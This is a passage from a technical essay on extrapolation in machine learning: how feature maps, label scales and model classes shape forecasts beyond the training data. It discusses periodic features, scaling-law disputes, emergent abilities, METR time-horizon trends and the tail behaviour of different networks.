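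Aguilar and colleagues call this decline graceful, and it is for small frequency errors. A frequency 2% too low gives an error of 0.052. But they tested only one period ahead. The slip grows by 40° with each further period, so after four or five periods the predicted wave would be almost upside down. Even one period ahead, a frequency 25% too high gave an error of 0.575, slightly worse than with no map.

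The error on W revealed a frequency that was too high but not one that was too low. At a frequency of 1.1 the error was 0.071, compared with 0.008 for the exact map, while at 0.9 it was only 0.004. When the frequency is too high, the features go round the circle more than once, so inputs at opposite ends of W share the same features but have different outputs, and no network can fit both. When it is too low, all the training inputs have different features, so this conflict does not arise.

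The network did not reliably find the frequency by itself either. In the version with one input, Aguilar and colleagues let training adjust the frequencies from deliberately poor random starting values. The error varied widely between runs and averaged 0.736 over 100 runs, compared with 0.949 for raw inputs and 0.004 for the exact map.

Wrapping only some of the inputs had a more surprising effect. With four inputs, the results were:

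| Inputs with the exact map | Error beyond W |
|---|---|
| none | 0.353 |
| one | 0.503 |
| two | 0.599 |
| three | 0.535 |
| all four | 0.009 |

A partly correct map was worse than no map, and every row except the last was worse than predicting the mean (0.246). Aguilar and colleagues attribute this to the product in the target, which couples the inputs. An error in one of the four factors makes the product wrong even if the other three are accurate.

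That explains why a partial map doesn't help with the product, but it can't fully explain the errors in the table. The product term is typically only about 0.09, much smaller than those errors, and a network that handled the rest of the target input by input would have improved with every correct feature. The errors probably also come from the way an MLP mixes its inputs. To fit a product, its hidden units must combine wrapped and raw inputs, so a raw input far outside its training range also disturbs the contributions of the wrapped ones. The sweep used only this coupled target, and repeating it with a plain sum would show how much of the error depends on the coupling.

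### Counting parameters in scaling laws

The choice of input scale has also had expensive consequences. Developers of language models train small models, plot the results on logarithmic axes and extend the line to larger models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that the best model size for a computing budget C grows as C^0.73. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in a study usually called Chinchilla, found that it grows as C^0.50. If the budget grows a thousandfold, the best model is 155 times as large under the first rule and 32 times as large under the second. Developers followed the first rule for some years and built models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on.

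Hoffmann's group counted all of a model's parameters, while Kaplan's group left out the embeddings, the table of numbers that turns each word or word fragment into a vector. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, estimate that a model with N non-embedding parameters has about N + 47,491·N^(1/3) in total. The embeddings make up half of the total when N is ten million but under 5% when N is a billion. If the best total size follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, the best size without embeddings must follow a curve, and most of the bend is at small sizes, where Kaplan's group had its data.

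Pearce and Song checked this by rewriting Hoffmann's fitted formula in terms of N and simulating models over Kaplan's range of sizes. A straight line through the results had a slope of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five very small models, and the same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

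Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that adding a constant to every parameter count changes the fitted slope, while multiplying every count by a constant does not. Multiplying shifts all the points equally along a logarithmic axis. Adding changes the counts of small models proportionally more than those of large ones, which bends the line. When they added or subtracted up to about 40 million parameters, the fitted exponent relating loss to model size ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. By contrast, three ways of reading Hoffmann's parameter counts, which differ by up to 15%, led to practically the same conclusions.

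A rival explanation blames the way Kaplan's group trained its models. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then corrected one factor at a time, using more than 900 training runs. They started from Kaplan's original exponent of 0.88, which his group had later adjusted to 0.73. On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed as follows:

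| Correction, added to those above | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.835 |
| Count the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup, the initial phase of small learning steps | 0.602 |
| Match the decay of the learning rate to each run's length | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.497 |

Counting explains well over a third of the fall here and nearly half on the other dataset, and training details explain the rest. These shares may depend on the order in which the corrections are made. Small models spent much of their training in the long warmup and needed extra text to recover, which made the best model size seem to grow faster with the budget than it does. Both Porian and colleagues and Pearce and Song found that learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann's group had suspected, makes little difference.

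The two explanations are compatible, but they differ on how much training details matter. Pearce and Song found only a small effect after tuning the learning rate, though none of their models had more than 4.6 million parameters. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) has since reproduced the discrepancy with two-layer language models by including or leaving out the embeddings. Training details probably contributed to Kaplan's figure, but they can't explain why a single set of runs gives 0.49 on one axis and 0.74 on the other.

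## The label map: which scale the model predicts on

The label map ψ sets the vertical axis of a graph, whereas the dispute over scaling laws was about the horizontal axis. A straight line on one scale is a curve on another, so the choice of label can change a forecast from steady growth to explosive growth.

The functions x² and 4^(x−1) both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and between those points they never differ by more than 0.27. Beyond 2 they separate quickly: they reach 9 and 16 at x = 3, and 25 and 256 at x = 5. Someone who knows only the two shared points can draw a straight line through them on several pairs of scales:

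| Label | Input | Resulting curve | Value at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | log x | 1 + 3·log₂x | 11 |
| y | x | 3x − 2 | 28 |
| √y | x | x² | 100 |
| log y | log x | x² | 100 |
| log y | x | 4^(x−1) | 262,144 |

The last two rows repeat pairings covered under input maps: with log y as the label, using log x as the feature gives a power law and using x gives an exponential. The square-root row gives x² without any logarithm, so more than one choice of feature and label can be right for the same function. Logarithms cover more cases, because they make every power law linear, while the square root does this only for squares. Small changes of label also matter. Predicting the fourth root of y from x gives about 500 at x = 10, where x² is 100.

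In the experiment on x² and the exponential, OLS extrapolated well only with the right pairing of feature and label. A straight line with no logarithms missed x² by 61.8% and the exponential by 99.9%. Aguilar and colleagues also scored each wrong forecast against the other function. OLS that predicted log y from x, trained on data from x², came within 13.5% of the exponential, almost as close as when it was trained on the exponential's own data. OLS that predicted log y from log x, trained on the exponential, came within 5.6% of x². The pairing therefore influenced the forecast far more than the function that produced the data.

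The window did contain a clue here, since the wrong pairing's error on W was about 3%, against about 1% for the right one.

### What a logarithm does to noise

OLS treats every label as equally reliable. If the label is log y, it assumes log y = log f(x) + η, where the noise η has the same spread everywhere. On the original scale, y = f(x)·e^η, so the noise multiplies the true value instead of adding to it. A typical error might be 10% of sales, which is 10 items on a day with 100 sales and 40 on a day with 400.

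Many quantities vary in this way, but the experiment's data did not. Aguilar and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to y itself, and note that this means OLS on log y is no longer the maximum-likelihood method. Noise of 0.2 moves log y by about 0.2 where y is 1, but by only about 0.05 where y is 4. OLS gives these points equal weight, although the second is much more informative.

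Taking logs also introduces a small bias, because the logarithm is concave and an error of −0.2 lowers log y by more than an error of +0.2 raises it. On average this lowers log y by about 0.02 where y is 1 and by about 0.001 where y is 4, which tilts the fitted line upwards. The effect is hardly noticeable inside W, but for the exponential the tilt alone raises the forecast at x = 10 by roughly 15%.

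Additive noise can also make a small y negative, and a negative number has no logarithm. The experiment's code replaces any value below 10⁻⁸ with 10⁻⁸, whose logarithm is −18.4, so a single such point could badly distort the fit. The true values were at least 1, so a negative y would have required noise at least five standard deviations below zero. Data with many values near zero, such as daily sales of a rare item, are more likely to have this problem.

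### Returning to ordinary units

Suppose the model is right and log y is normally distributed around μ with standard deviation σ. Half the values of log y lie below μ, so half the values of y lie below e^μ. Converting the prediction back with ψ⁻¹ therefore gives the *median* of y. The mean is higher because an upward error on the log scale becomes a larger error on the original scale than an equal downward one. If sales are equally likely to be half or double 100, their mean is (50 + 200)/2 = 125.

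For normal noise one can work out the difference exactly. Write log y = μ + σz, where z is a standard normal variable. The mean of y is then e^μ times the average of e^(σz), which is

∫ e^(σz) · e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz.

Completing the square turns the exponent σz − z²/2 into σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2. The first part is a constant, and the rest is a normal density with its centre moved to σ, which integrates to 1. So

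mean of y = e^μ · exp(σ²/2).

The correction factor is 1.02 for σ = 0.2, 1.13 for σ = 0.5 and 1.65 for σ = 1. A shop that orders stock for a whole year needs the mean, and therefore the correction, because yearly sales are a sum. Someone who wants a figure that sales are as likely to exceed as to miss needs the uncorrected median. The factor assumes that the noise is normal and that σ stays the same beyond W. If σ is constant, the correction raises every forecast by the same proportion, so it cannot fix a wrong pairing.

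### Predicting changes instead of levels

Some models cannot forecast beyond the range of their training labels. A decision tree predicts the average label of the training examples that end up in the same branch, so its predictions never exceed the largest training label. If a shop's monthly sales are 100, 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150, a tree that predicts sales will never forecast more than 150.

We can fix this by training the tree to predict the change since the previous month. Each recorded change is 10, so the tree predicts 10. Adding this to the last record gives 160 for the next month, and adding it again gives 170 for the month after. The tree's predictions are as bounded as before, but the bound now applies to the monthly change, so the level can rise indefinitely. The label map is ψ(y) = y − (previous y), and its inverse adds the previous value back. Netanyahu and colleagues similarly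 describe a new input by its difference from a known input, the anchor.

Predicting the change in y assumes that future changes will resemble past ones. A constant change in y produces a straight line. A shop that grows by 10% a month needs changes in log y instead, which are constant for that shop and produce an exponential. Differencing also discards information about the level. If sales reach 300 on a festival day and always return to about 100 afterwards, a model that predicts no change on average will start from 300 and keep forecasting 300.

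Noise also matters more when the model predicts changes. The average of the recorded changes is the last record minus the first, divided by the number of steps, because the records in between cancel. If the last of the six monthly records is 20 too high by chance, the average change is 4 too high. A forecast six months ahead is then 44 too high, with 20 coming from the starting point and 24 from the accumulated changes.

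### Predicting a set of bins

A forecaster can also split the possible outputs into bins and have the model give each bin a probability. The original version of Chronos, a time-series model that Amazon researchers released in 2024, does this. It divides a series by the average absolute value of the data it receives, then assigns each scaled value to one of about 4,000 equal bins between −15 and 15. Using a language-model architecture with bins in place of words, it predicts the next bin, adds the result to the series and repeats.

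No forecast can therefore exceed 15 times the average record. Suppose the records are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. Their average is 102.3, so the ceiling is about 1,535. The model can predict the next value, 1,024, but not the one after it, 2,048. If the user supplies base-2 logarithms instead, the records run from 0 to 9 with an average of 4.5, and the ceiling of 67.5 leaves room for another 58 doublings. The bins then no longer prevent the model from continuing the trend, though it may still fail to do so.

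Binning isn't strictly a label map in the sense used here, because rounding has no exact inverse. When the recorded values average 100, each bin is about 0.7 wide, and the model can't represent variation much smaller than that. But it can represent distributions of any shape within its range. If tomorrow's sales will be either 100 or 400, it can give high probability to both, while a model that minimises squared error predicts a number in between.

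### All-or-nothing scores and emergent abilities

The choice of label also affects forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that one cannot predict such abilities simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models.

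In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens (words or word fragments), the model gets each one right with probability p, and the score counts only fully correct answers. If the errors are independent, the score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.97, the score rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, 35% and 74%. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) generalizes the argument to any non-linear score such as xⁿ, which looks like a sudden jump when sampled at only a few points. On a test of only 100 questions, a model with a true score of 0.1% will most likely get nothing right, and so appear to lack the ability altogether.

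In this example, the right label is the tenth root of the score. A forecaster can take the root, extend the trend in p, and raise the result to the tenth power. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the argument this way, with exact-match scores that jump while token probabilities and the training loss follow smooth power laws.

One reply is that a measure may be smooth because it measures something other than the ability in question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues this for multiple-choice questions, where the ability is telling right options from wrong ones. The probability a model gives to the correct option can rise without this ability, for example because the model has learnt that answers are single letters. The paper objects similarly to the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the predicted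 probabilities and the truth. With four equally common answers, a model that always gives A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 1/4 scores half that, 0.75, although neither model's predictions depend on the questions.

The same paper reports that abilities appear once a model's pretraining loss falls below a certain level, and that this threshold remains even with continuous measures. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the paper therefore redefines an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack. Schaeffer's group changed the measure of ability on the vertical axis, and this paper, in reply, also changes the horizontal axis from model size to loss.

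The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes that the jumps disappear, because performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script, remains discontinuous under the alternative measures. It also questions the criterion by which Schaeffer's group found that most measures in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, show no emergence. That criterion counts a gap between the best and worst scores as emergent if it is 100 times as large as the median difference.

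The scoring argument seems right about exact-match scores on long answers, where the arithmetic alone produces a steep rise. It doesn't show that every ability improves smoothly on some measure. The useful test for a forecaster is whether small models' results on a scale chosen in advance predict a larger model's score. A smooth curve drawn after the larger model's results are known doesn't meet that test, and a user who needs entirely correct answers still sees the steep rise.

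### A year ahead in hours or in doublings

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of tasks, using a method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt the tasks, most of which are in software, and the time they take on each one measures its difficulty. For each AI model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which this curve gives a 50% chance of success, not the time the model itself spends working.

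*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours. If the doubling continues for a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about 10, to about 270 hours. A straight line in hours, drawn from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, rises by 1.3 hours a month and reaches only about 43 hours a year later.

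Only part of that difference comes from the scale. A straight line through the same two points on a log scale doubles every 4.2 months and gives about 195 hours. The rest of the gap to 270 comes from the faster doubling in METR's estimate. The two points also come from different task sets. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the older set took people eight hours or less, and METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks, so the apparent rise of 26 hours reflects both progress by the models and a change in the test.

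A straight line in hours still fits the past poorly. Extended backwards, it reaches zero in February 2025 and gives earlier models negative horizons. METR found that an exponential fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no slowing. But the data cannot rule out a ceiling whose effect is not yet visible, and METR points out that small differences in early data can put the ceiling almost anywhere. For example, a logistic curve that starts by doubling every 3.6 months and has a ceiling of 100 hours can pass through 27 hours now. That curve gives 0.8 hours twenty months ago, which is close to the measured value, and 79 hours a year from now.

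A forecast recorded in advance tests the scale better than a fit to old data. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, mainly by extrapolating the earlier doublings. Cotra revisited the forecast that March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), after a new model had reached about 12 hours. A straight line from one hour in March 2025 to five in November would have reached only about 11 hours by the end of 2026, and the new estimate had passed that by February. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since the estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's revised guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is much closer to the original forecast of 24, but the revised guess concerned tasks like those in the older set.

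Cotra's range was also roughly symmetric on a log scale, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. If we treat it as lognormal, σ is about 0.58, and the median of 24 hours corresponds to a mean of about 28.

Using a log scale assumes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as large a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of that time. The step from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much smaller than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A system that improved steadily would have crossed the 2 to 30 minute range quickly, which would have looked like a burst of progress on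 METR's graph.

Errors in the human times have a more predictable effect. If every time is too long by the same factor, all the points on a log scale move by the same distance and the doubling time stays the same, just as multiplying every parameter count by a constant does not change the slope of a scaling law. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applied to the year-ahead forecast of 270 hours, that factor would give a range of about 120 to 630 hours. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time too. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

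Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that progress can be called exponential only on a scale where each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature, and that no measure of AI ability has this property. This is a strong argument against using the graph to measure how fast intelligence is growing. It has less force against a forecast of the horizon itself, such as "270 hours by November 2027", which will turn out right or wrong whether or not hours measure ability evenly.

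Such a forecast covers only the kinds of tasks METR timed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also had models design new AI evaluations, a task that requires judgement and has no automatic check. METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

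## The model class: how fitted models continue beyond their data

Features and labels set the axes of the graph, and the model class determines how a fitted curve continues past the last data point. Suppose the data come from x² on [−3, 3], with x as the only feature and no label map. Most common model classes can follow the parabola closely inside this window. At x = 200, where the true value is 40,000, their predictions are very different:

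| Model | Behaviour beyond the data | Prediction at x = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | straight line | about 1,190 |
| GELU network | straight line, eventually | 1,100 |
| Sigmoid network | levels off | roughly 20 to 23 |
| Decision tree | constant | at most 9 |
| Gaussian process (zero prior mean, smooth kernel) | returns to the prior mean | 0 |

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured the GELU and sigmoid figures on trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units. The other figures follow from the form of each model.

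### Three networks and a parabola

A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) computes a function made of straight pieces, and the last piece continues indefinitely. Suppose the network is fitted to x² on data that end at x = 3. The slope of x² there is 6, so a network that fits well continues at roughly 6x − 9. Its error is then about (x − 3)², which is 0.01 at x = 3.1, 9 at x = 6 and 38,809 at x = 200.

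More data from the window doesn't change this. When Rocha and colleagues increased the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error of their twelve-unit networks inside the window fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the outermost pieces were still straight. The number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12, so most of the improvement came from placing them better.

A sigmoid unit rises along an S-shaped curve from one constant to another. Far enough from the data, every unit is on a flat part of its curve, so the network's output is constant too. In Rocha and colleagues' fit, the output levelled off near 20 on one side of the data and near 23 on the other. Both are well above 9, the value at the edge of the data, because some units were still partway up their curves there and kept rising beyond it before flattening out.

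The GELU, which many language models use, multiplies its input by a normal probability: u·Φ(u). It is close to u when u is large and positive, and close to zero when u is large and negative. One might therefore expect a GELU network to grow on one side and flatten on the other, but it usually grows on both. The reason is that a fit to a symmetric curve normally needs units facing each way. Two opposite units add up to

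xΦ(x) − xΦ(−x) = x(2Φ(x) − 1),

which approaches |x| in both directions. In the 64-unit network, 34 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, and the two tails had slopes of 5.50 and −5.93. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 more networks of various widths, and 14 of them grew on both sides. The exception had only positive input weights, so it flattened on the left.

The GELU network followed the parabola better than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did between −6 and 6. Its good performance just outside the window did not continue far away, and by x = 200 its output was too low by a factor of 36.

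### How soon a ReLU network becomes straight

A network with finitely many kinks must eventually become straight, but that could happen far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that it happens quickly along inputs t·v, which move away from the origin in a fixed direction v as t grows. A hidden unit with input weights w eventually stays on if w·v is positive and off if it is negative, so the network's slope approaches a final value. They proved that the gap between the slope at t and this final value shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

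The theorem covers networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer, trained in infinitely small steps. Ordinary networks of different depths and widths behaved similarly in experiments. Just outside the training range, a straight line accounted for over 99% of the variance in their predictions along each direction.

The slope can differ between directions. For example, |x₁| + |x₂| is straight along every ray from the origin, but steeper along some rays than others. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks could extrapolate sums of this kind with suitable training settings, but failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots.

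A ReLU network needs more varied data than OLS to learn a linear target, because it can also express nonlinear functions. If every training input is positive, x and |x| fit equally well, and the network can express both. OLS on x cannot express |x|, so it learns x from the same data. Xu and colleagues prove that in the idealised setting a ReLU network learns a linear target everywhere if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. In d dimensions, 2d examples are enough if they consist of a point and its mirror image on each axis, whereas OLS without a constant needs only d. In their experiments, the extrapolation error rose sharply when some input variables took only one sign.

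### Trees and Gaussian processes

Outside the range of its training data, a decision tree repeats the value of one of its leaves, the end points of its branches. Differencing the labels is one way to avoid this, and putting a small model in each leaf is another. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) notes that linear models in the leaves allow some extrapolation, but can extrapolate too aggressively and be overconfident when a leaf contains few examples. The paper uses Gaussian processes instead.

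A *Gaussian process* treats the values of the unknown function as jointly normal random variables. The user supplies a prior mean m(x), the expected value before any data, and a *kernel* k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. After one noise-free observation y₀ at x₀, the prediction is

m(x) + [k(x, x₀)/k(x₀, x₀)]·(y₀ − m(x₀)).

The observed surprise, y₀ − m(x₀), therefore carries over to x only as far as the kernel links x to x₀.

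The shop with busy Saturdays averages 150 items a day over its 24 recorded days, and its last record is 400 on day 27. We can use the average as the prior mean of a Gaussian process. With the common squared-exponential kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), and ℓ = 2 days, the last record raises the forecast for day 34 by 250·e^(−6.125), or about half an item, to 150.5. A periodic kernel with a period of seven days makes days 27 and 34 perfectly correlated, so the forecast is 400. A linear kernel would continue a straight line. The rule that Gaussian processes return to their prior mean holds for kernels that fade with distance.

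The prior mean can also contain a trend. Andonovikj and colleagues fit the prior mean and the kernel's parameters to the data in each leaf of a tree. On an artificial rising curve, the predictions of an ordinary tree of the same type flattened at the edge of the data, while those of the version with Gaussian processes continued upwards with a widening band of uncertainty. With a squared-exponential kernel, the band stops widening once it reaches the prior variance. The band doesn't account for the possibility that the kernel or the prior mean is wrong.

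### Networks that drift to a constant

Kang and colleagues found that networks with high-dimensional inputs tended towards a constant output as the inputs became more unlike the training data, which seems to conflict with the straight lines. The constant was close to the best prediction one could make without looking at the input. That prediction is the mean of the training labels for squared error, and the class frequencies for a classifier. If 70% of the training images showed healthy tissue, the output would drift towards a 70% probability of healthy tissue. Kang and colleagues saw this on eight datasets, with convolutional networks and Transformers and with several loss functions.

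Rocha and colleagues argue that each finding holds for a different kind of network. A classifier's probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so they can't diverge. Many large networks also include normalisation layers, which rescale and so limit the internal activity. In high dimensions, an unfamiliar input may then activate the learned features so weakly that the constants added in each layer largely determine the output. A plain regression network with a few inputs has none of these limits, and Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim about divergence to such networks.

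Distance probably also means something different in the two cases. Going from x = 3 to x = 200 moves the input far along one ray, as in Xu and colleagues' theorem. Pixel values in all photographs lie between the same minimum and maximum, so a photograph may be very unusual without being far out along any ray.

Neither behaviour means the model has learned the target. Rocha and colleagues consider the constant more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible average than an absurdly large number. But the constant's error stays bounded when the target is bounded, unlike a straight line's.

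### Building a wave into the units

One remedy for straight tails is to change the activation function. In 2020 Liu Ziyin, Tilman Hartwig and Masahito Ueda proposed u + sin²(u) for periodic targets. Since sin²(u) = (1 − cos 2u)/2, each unit is a straight line plus a wave, and a network with one layer of these units can continue both a trend and an oscillation. Aguilar and colleagues note that this puts the assumption of periodicity in the model class, whereas sine and cosine features would put it in the feature map.

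Xu and colleagues tested the more general idea with tanh, cosine and quadratic units. Networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target, but each activation had a limitation. A network of quadratic units extrapolated a quadratic target with one hidden layer but not with three, which can produce polynomials of degree 8. Networks of tanh units extrapolated a tanh target only when the training range was wide. Cosine units were so hard to train on high-dimensional data that Xu and colleagues used only one or two inputs.

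Periodic units must still learn the right frequency, and Aguilar and colleagues' network with adjustable frequencies often failed to do so. The target may also not repeat at regular intervals. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on sin(x² + y²), whose ripples get closer together further from the origin, using points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from it. The training loss was about 6 to 100 times lower with sine units than with ReLU units. But at distances from 2.2 to 4, the error was 1.10 to 1.31 with sine units and 2.33 with ReLU units. The target stays between -1 and 1, so always predicting zero would have given a lower error than either.

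### Features and class have to match

When fitted to log x and log y, OLS extrapolated x² well (3.2% error), but the MLP did not (83.3%). Aguilar and colleagues explain that the MLP doesn't exploit the linearity. The activation function probably matters more than this explanation suggests. Their MLP uses tanh units, which flatten like sigmoids, so its predictions level off on the logarithmic scale too. A prediction that stayed at 4, the value at the edge of the window, would have an error of 90%. A ReLU network would continue along a straight line in these coordinates, which corresponds to a power law. The slope of its last linear piece would set the exponent, and an error of 0.2 in the exponent would change the prediction at x = 10 by about 38%.

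For sin(x)cos(2x) the order is reversed. Aguilar and colleagues used the features sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x, trained on [−π, π] and tested on [2π, 4π]. OLS had an OOD error of about 82% and the MLP 2.5%. An identity for products of waves shows why:

sin(x)cos(2x) = ½ sin 3x − ½ sin x.

No weighted sum of the four features contains sin 3x. The best OLS fit is −½ sin x, which misses the other half of the formula, and the average size of the missing part works out to exactly the measured 82%. The MLP can combine features nonlinearly, for instance through sin 3x = 3 sin x − 4 sin³x. It can also flatten far from the data without harm, because the periodic features stay within the range of the training data.

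OLS would succeed with the product of sin x and cos 2x as an extra feature. Whether a target is too complicated for a linear model therefore depends on whether the feature map or the model class has to compute the product.

One of the two mismatches is also easier to notice. The training window for sin(x)cos(2x) covers a full period, so OLS is wrong there too, by about 82%, and anyone who looked at the training error would reject it. On the power law, the MLP's error inside the window was 1.4%, against 1.0% for OLS, so the mismatch is hard to detect from the training error.

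### Interactions and coverage

With many inputs, even well-matched features need enough data. Aguilar and colleagues studied this with their periodic benchmark, giving the network the exact sine and cosine of each of d inputs. They varied the *interaction order* of the target, the number of inputs that act jointly. A sum of separate effects has order 1, and a product of all d inputs has order d. The number of training points was Mᵈ, as many as in a grid with M positions per input. For targets of the highest order, the results were:

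| Inputs (d) | M | Training points | OOD R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 81 | −0.78 |
| 4 | 4 | 256 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 5 | 625 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 4 | 4,096 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 5 | 15,625 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 3 | 6,561 | −0.67 |
| 8 | 4 | 65,536 | 0.86 |

A negative R² means that the model does worse than predicting the mean. Aguilar and colleagues estimate that the network starts to work at about 4ᵈ points, where d is the number of inputs, but an R² of 0.99 took 5ᵈ. With eight inputs that would be 390,625 points, which was beyond their budget.

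They conclude that a model needs both the capacity to express the interactions and enough coverage. The benchmark supports the need for coverage better than the need for capacity. With four inputs, the network failed at 256 points and succeeded at 625, so the class could express the interaction but needed more data. OLS also failed on sin(x)cos(2x), which is clearer evidence about capacity because no amount of data would have helped.

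Aguilar and colleagues' figures for this benchmark don't support their further claim that the OOD score collapses even when the score inside the window is close to 1. At 256 points and four inputs, for example, R² was 0.66 both inside the window and beyond it. Similar scores are to be expected, because the exact features put every test input back among the training inputs. The low score came from a shortage of data, which an ordinary held-out test would have revealed.

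The exponential growth in the number of points needed also depends on the target. With four inputs, 256 points gave an R² of at least 0.98 for every interaction order below the maximum. In another run, Aguilar and colleagues used their earlier target, which combines the sines' average and product. With 12 inputs and 4,096 points, the error beyond the window was 0.008, compared with about 0.13 for predicting the mean. Under the 4ᵈ rule, 12 inputs would have required nearly 17 million points.

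This is because the product of 12 sines is tiny. Its share of the target is typically about 0.005, so the network could leave it out and learn only the average, which involves no interactions. With eight inputs that share is about 0.022 and the error was 0.028, so the network seems not to have learned the product there either. A modeller with good reason to think that effects mostly add up can therefore manage with far less data.

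### Does the match have to be exact?

Rocha and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from results like these, that a model generalises outside its training data only if its computation there is *structurally equivalent* to the mechanism that produced the data. This means that the parts and operations of the computation correspond to those of the mechanism, so that the two agree on every possible input. A computer that multiplies x by itself meets this condition for x², despite rounding errors, but a chain of short straight lines does not, however closely it fits. The condition concerns only what the model uses to make a prediction, not how it was trained.

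ReLU networks can extrapolate well when the target function continues in straight lines beyond the training data. For example, a ReLU network trained on both sides of zero extrapolates |x| with essentially no error, because |x| is a straight line on each side of zero. The training data must cover every kink in the function. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if its training data covers only three, it won't continue the pattern for the other forty-seven.

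Rocha and colleagues also searched for sin(x² + y²), where sine units had failed, among formulas built from a fixed list of operations. The search found the exact formula from the training points alone. When they removed sine from the list, the search returned a wrong formula whose training error was many orders of magnitude larger. Its success therefore depended on a person having included sine in the list.

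Exactness matters most when a model repeatedly takes its own output as input. If each step adds an error of up to ε and magnifies earlier errors by a factor L, the bound on the total error after n steps is ε(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). The total stays at zero if ε is zero, but with ε = 0.0001 and L = 1.5, the bound grows from 0.0001 after one step to 0.66 after twenty.

Approximate matches can still extrapolate usefully, as the periodic features with a slightly wrong frequency did one period ahead. Aguilar and colleagues also predicted the orbital periods of distant planets from those of planets close to their stars. The relevant law uses the star's mass. OLS had an error of 3.8% with the mass and 16.3% with the star's radius in its place, while an MLP on untransformed distance and mass had an error of 79%. Radius carries much of the same information as mass because heavier stars tend to be larger.

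The law is also an approximation, because it leaves out the planet's mass. So on a strict reading of the thesis, even the 3.8% model fails the test, and any power law with an exponent estimated from noisy data fails too.

Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is not a theorem, and they list results that would refute it. One is a fitted approximation that exactly matches a mechanism it cannot represent, even on test inputs chosen to make it fail. Hardly any approximation could pass this test, since one that matched exactly everywhere would no longer be an approximation. This protects the thesis from most counterexamples but also makes it less informative. The thesis is convincing as a claim about unlimited distance from the data. Over a limited distance, it matters how fast the mismatch grows, and a weak assumption can be enough to bound that. For example, if the second derivative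 of the true function never exceeds K in magnitude, a straight line with the right value and slope at the edge of the data is wrong by at most Ku²/2 at a distance u beyond it.

### Methods that assume less

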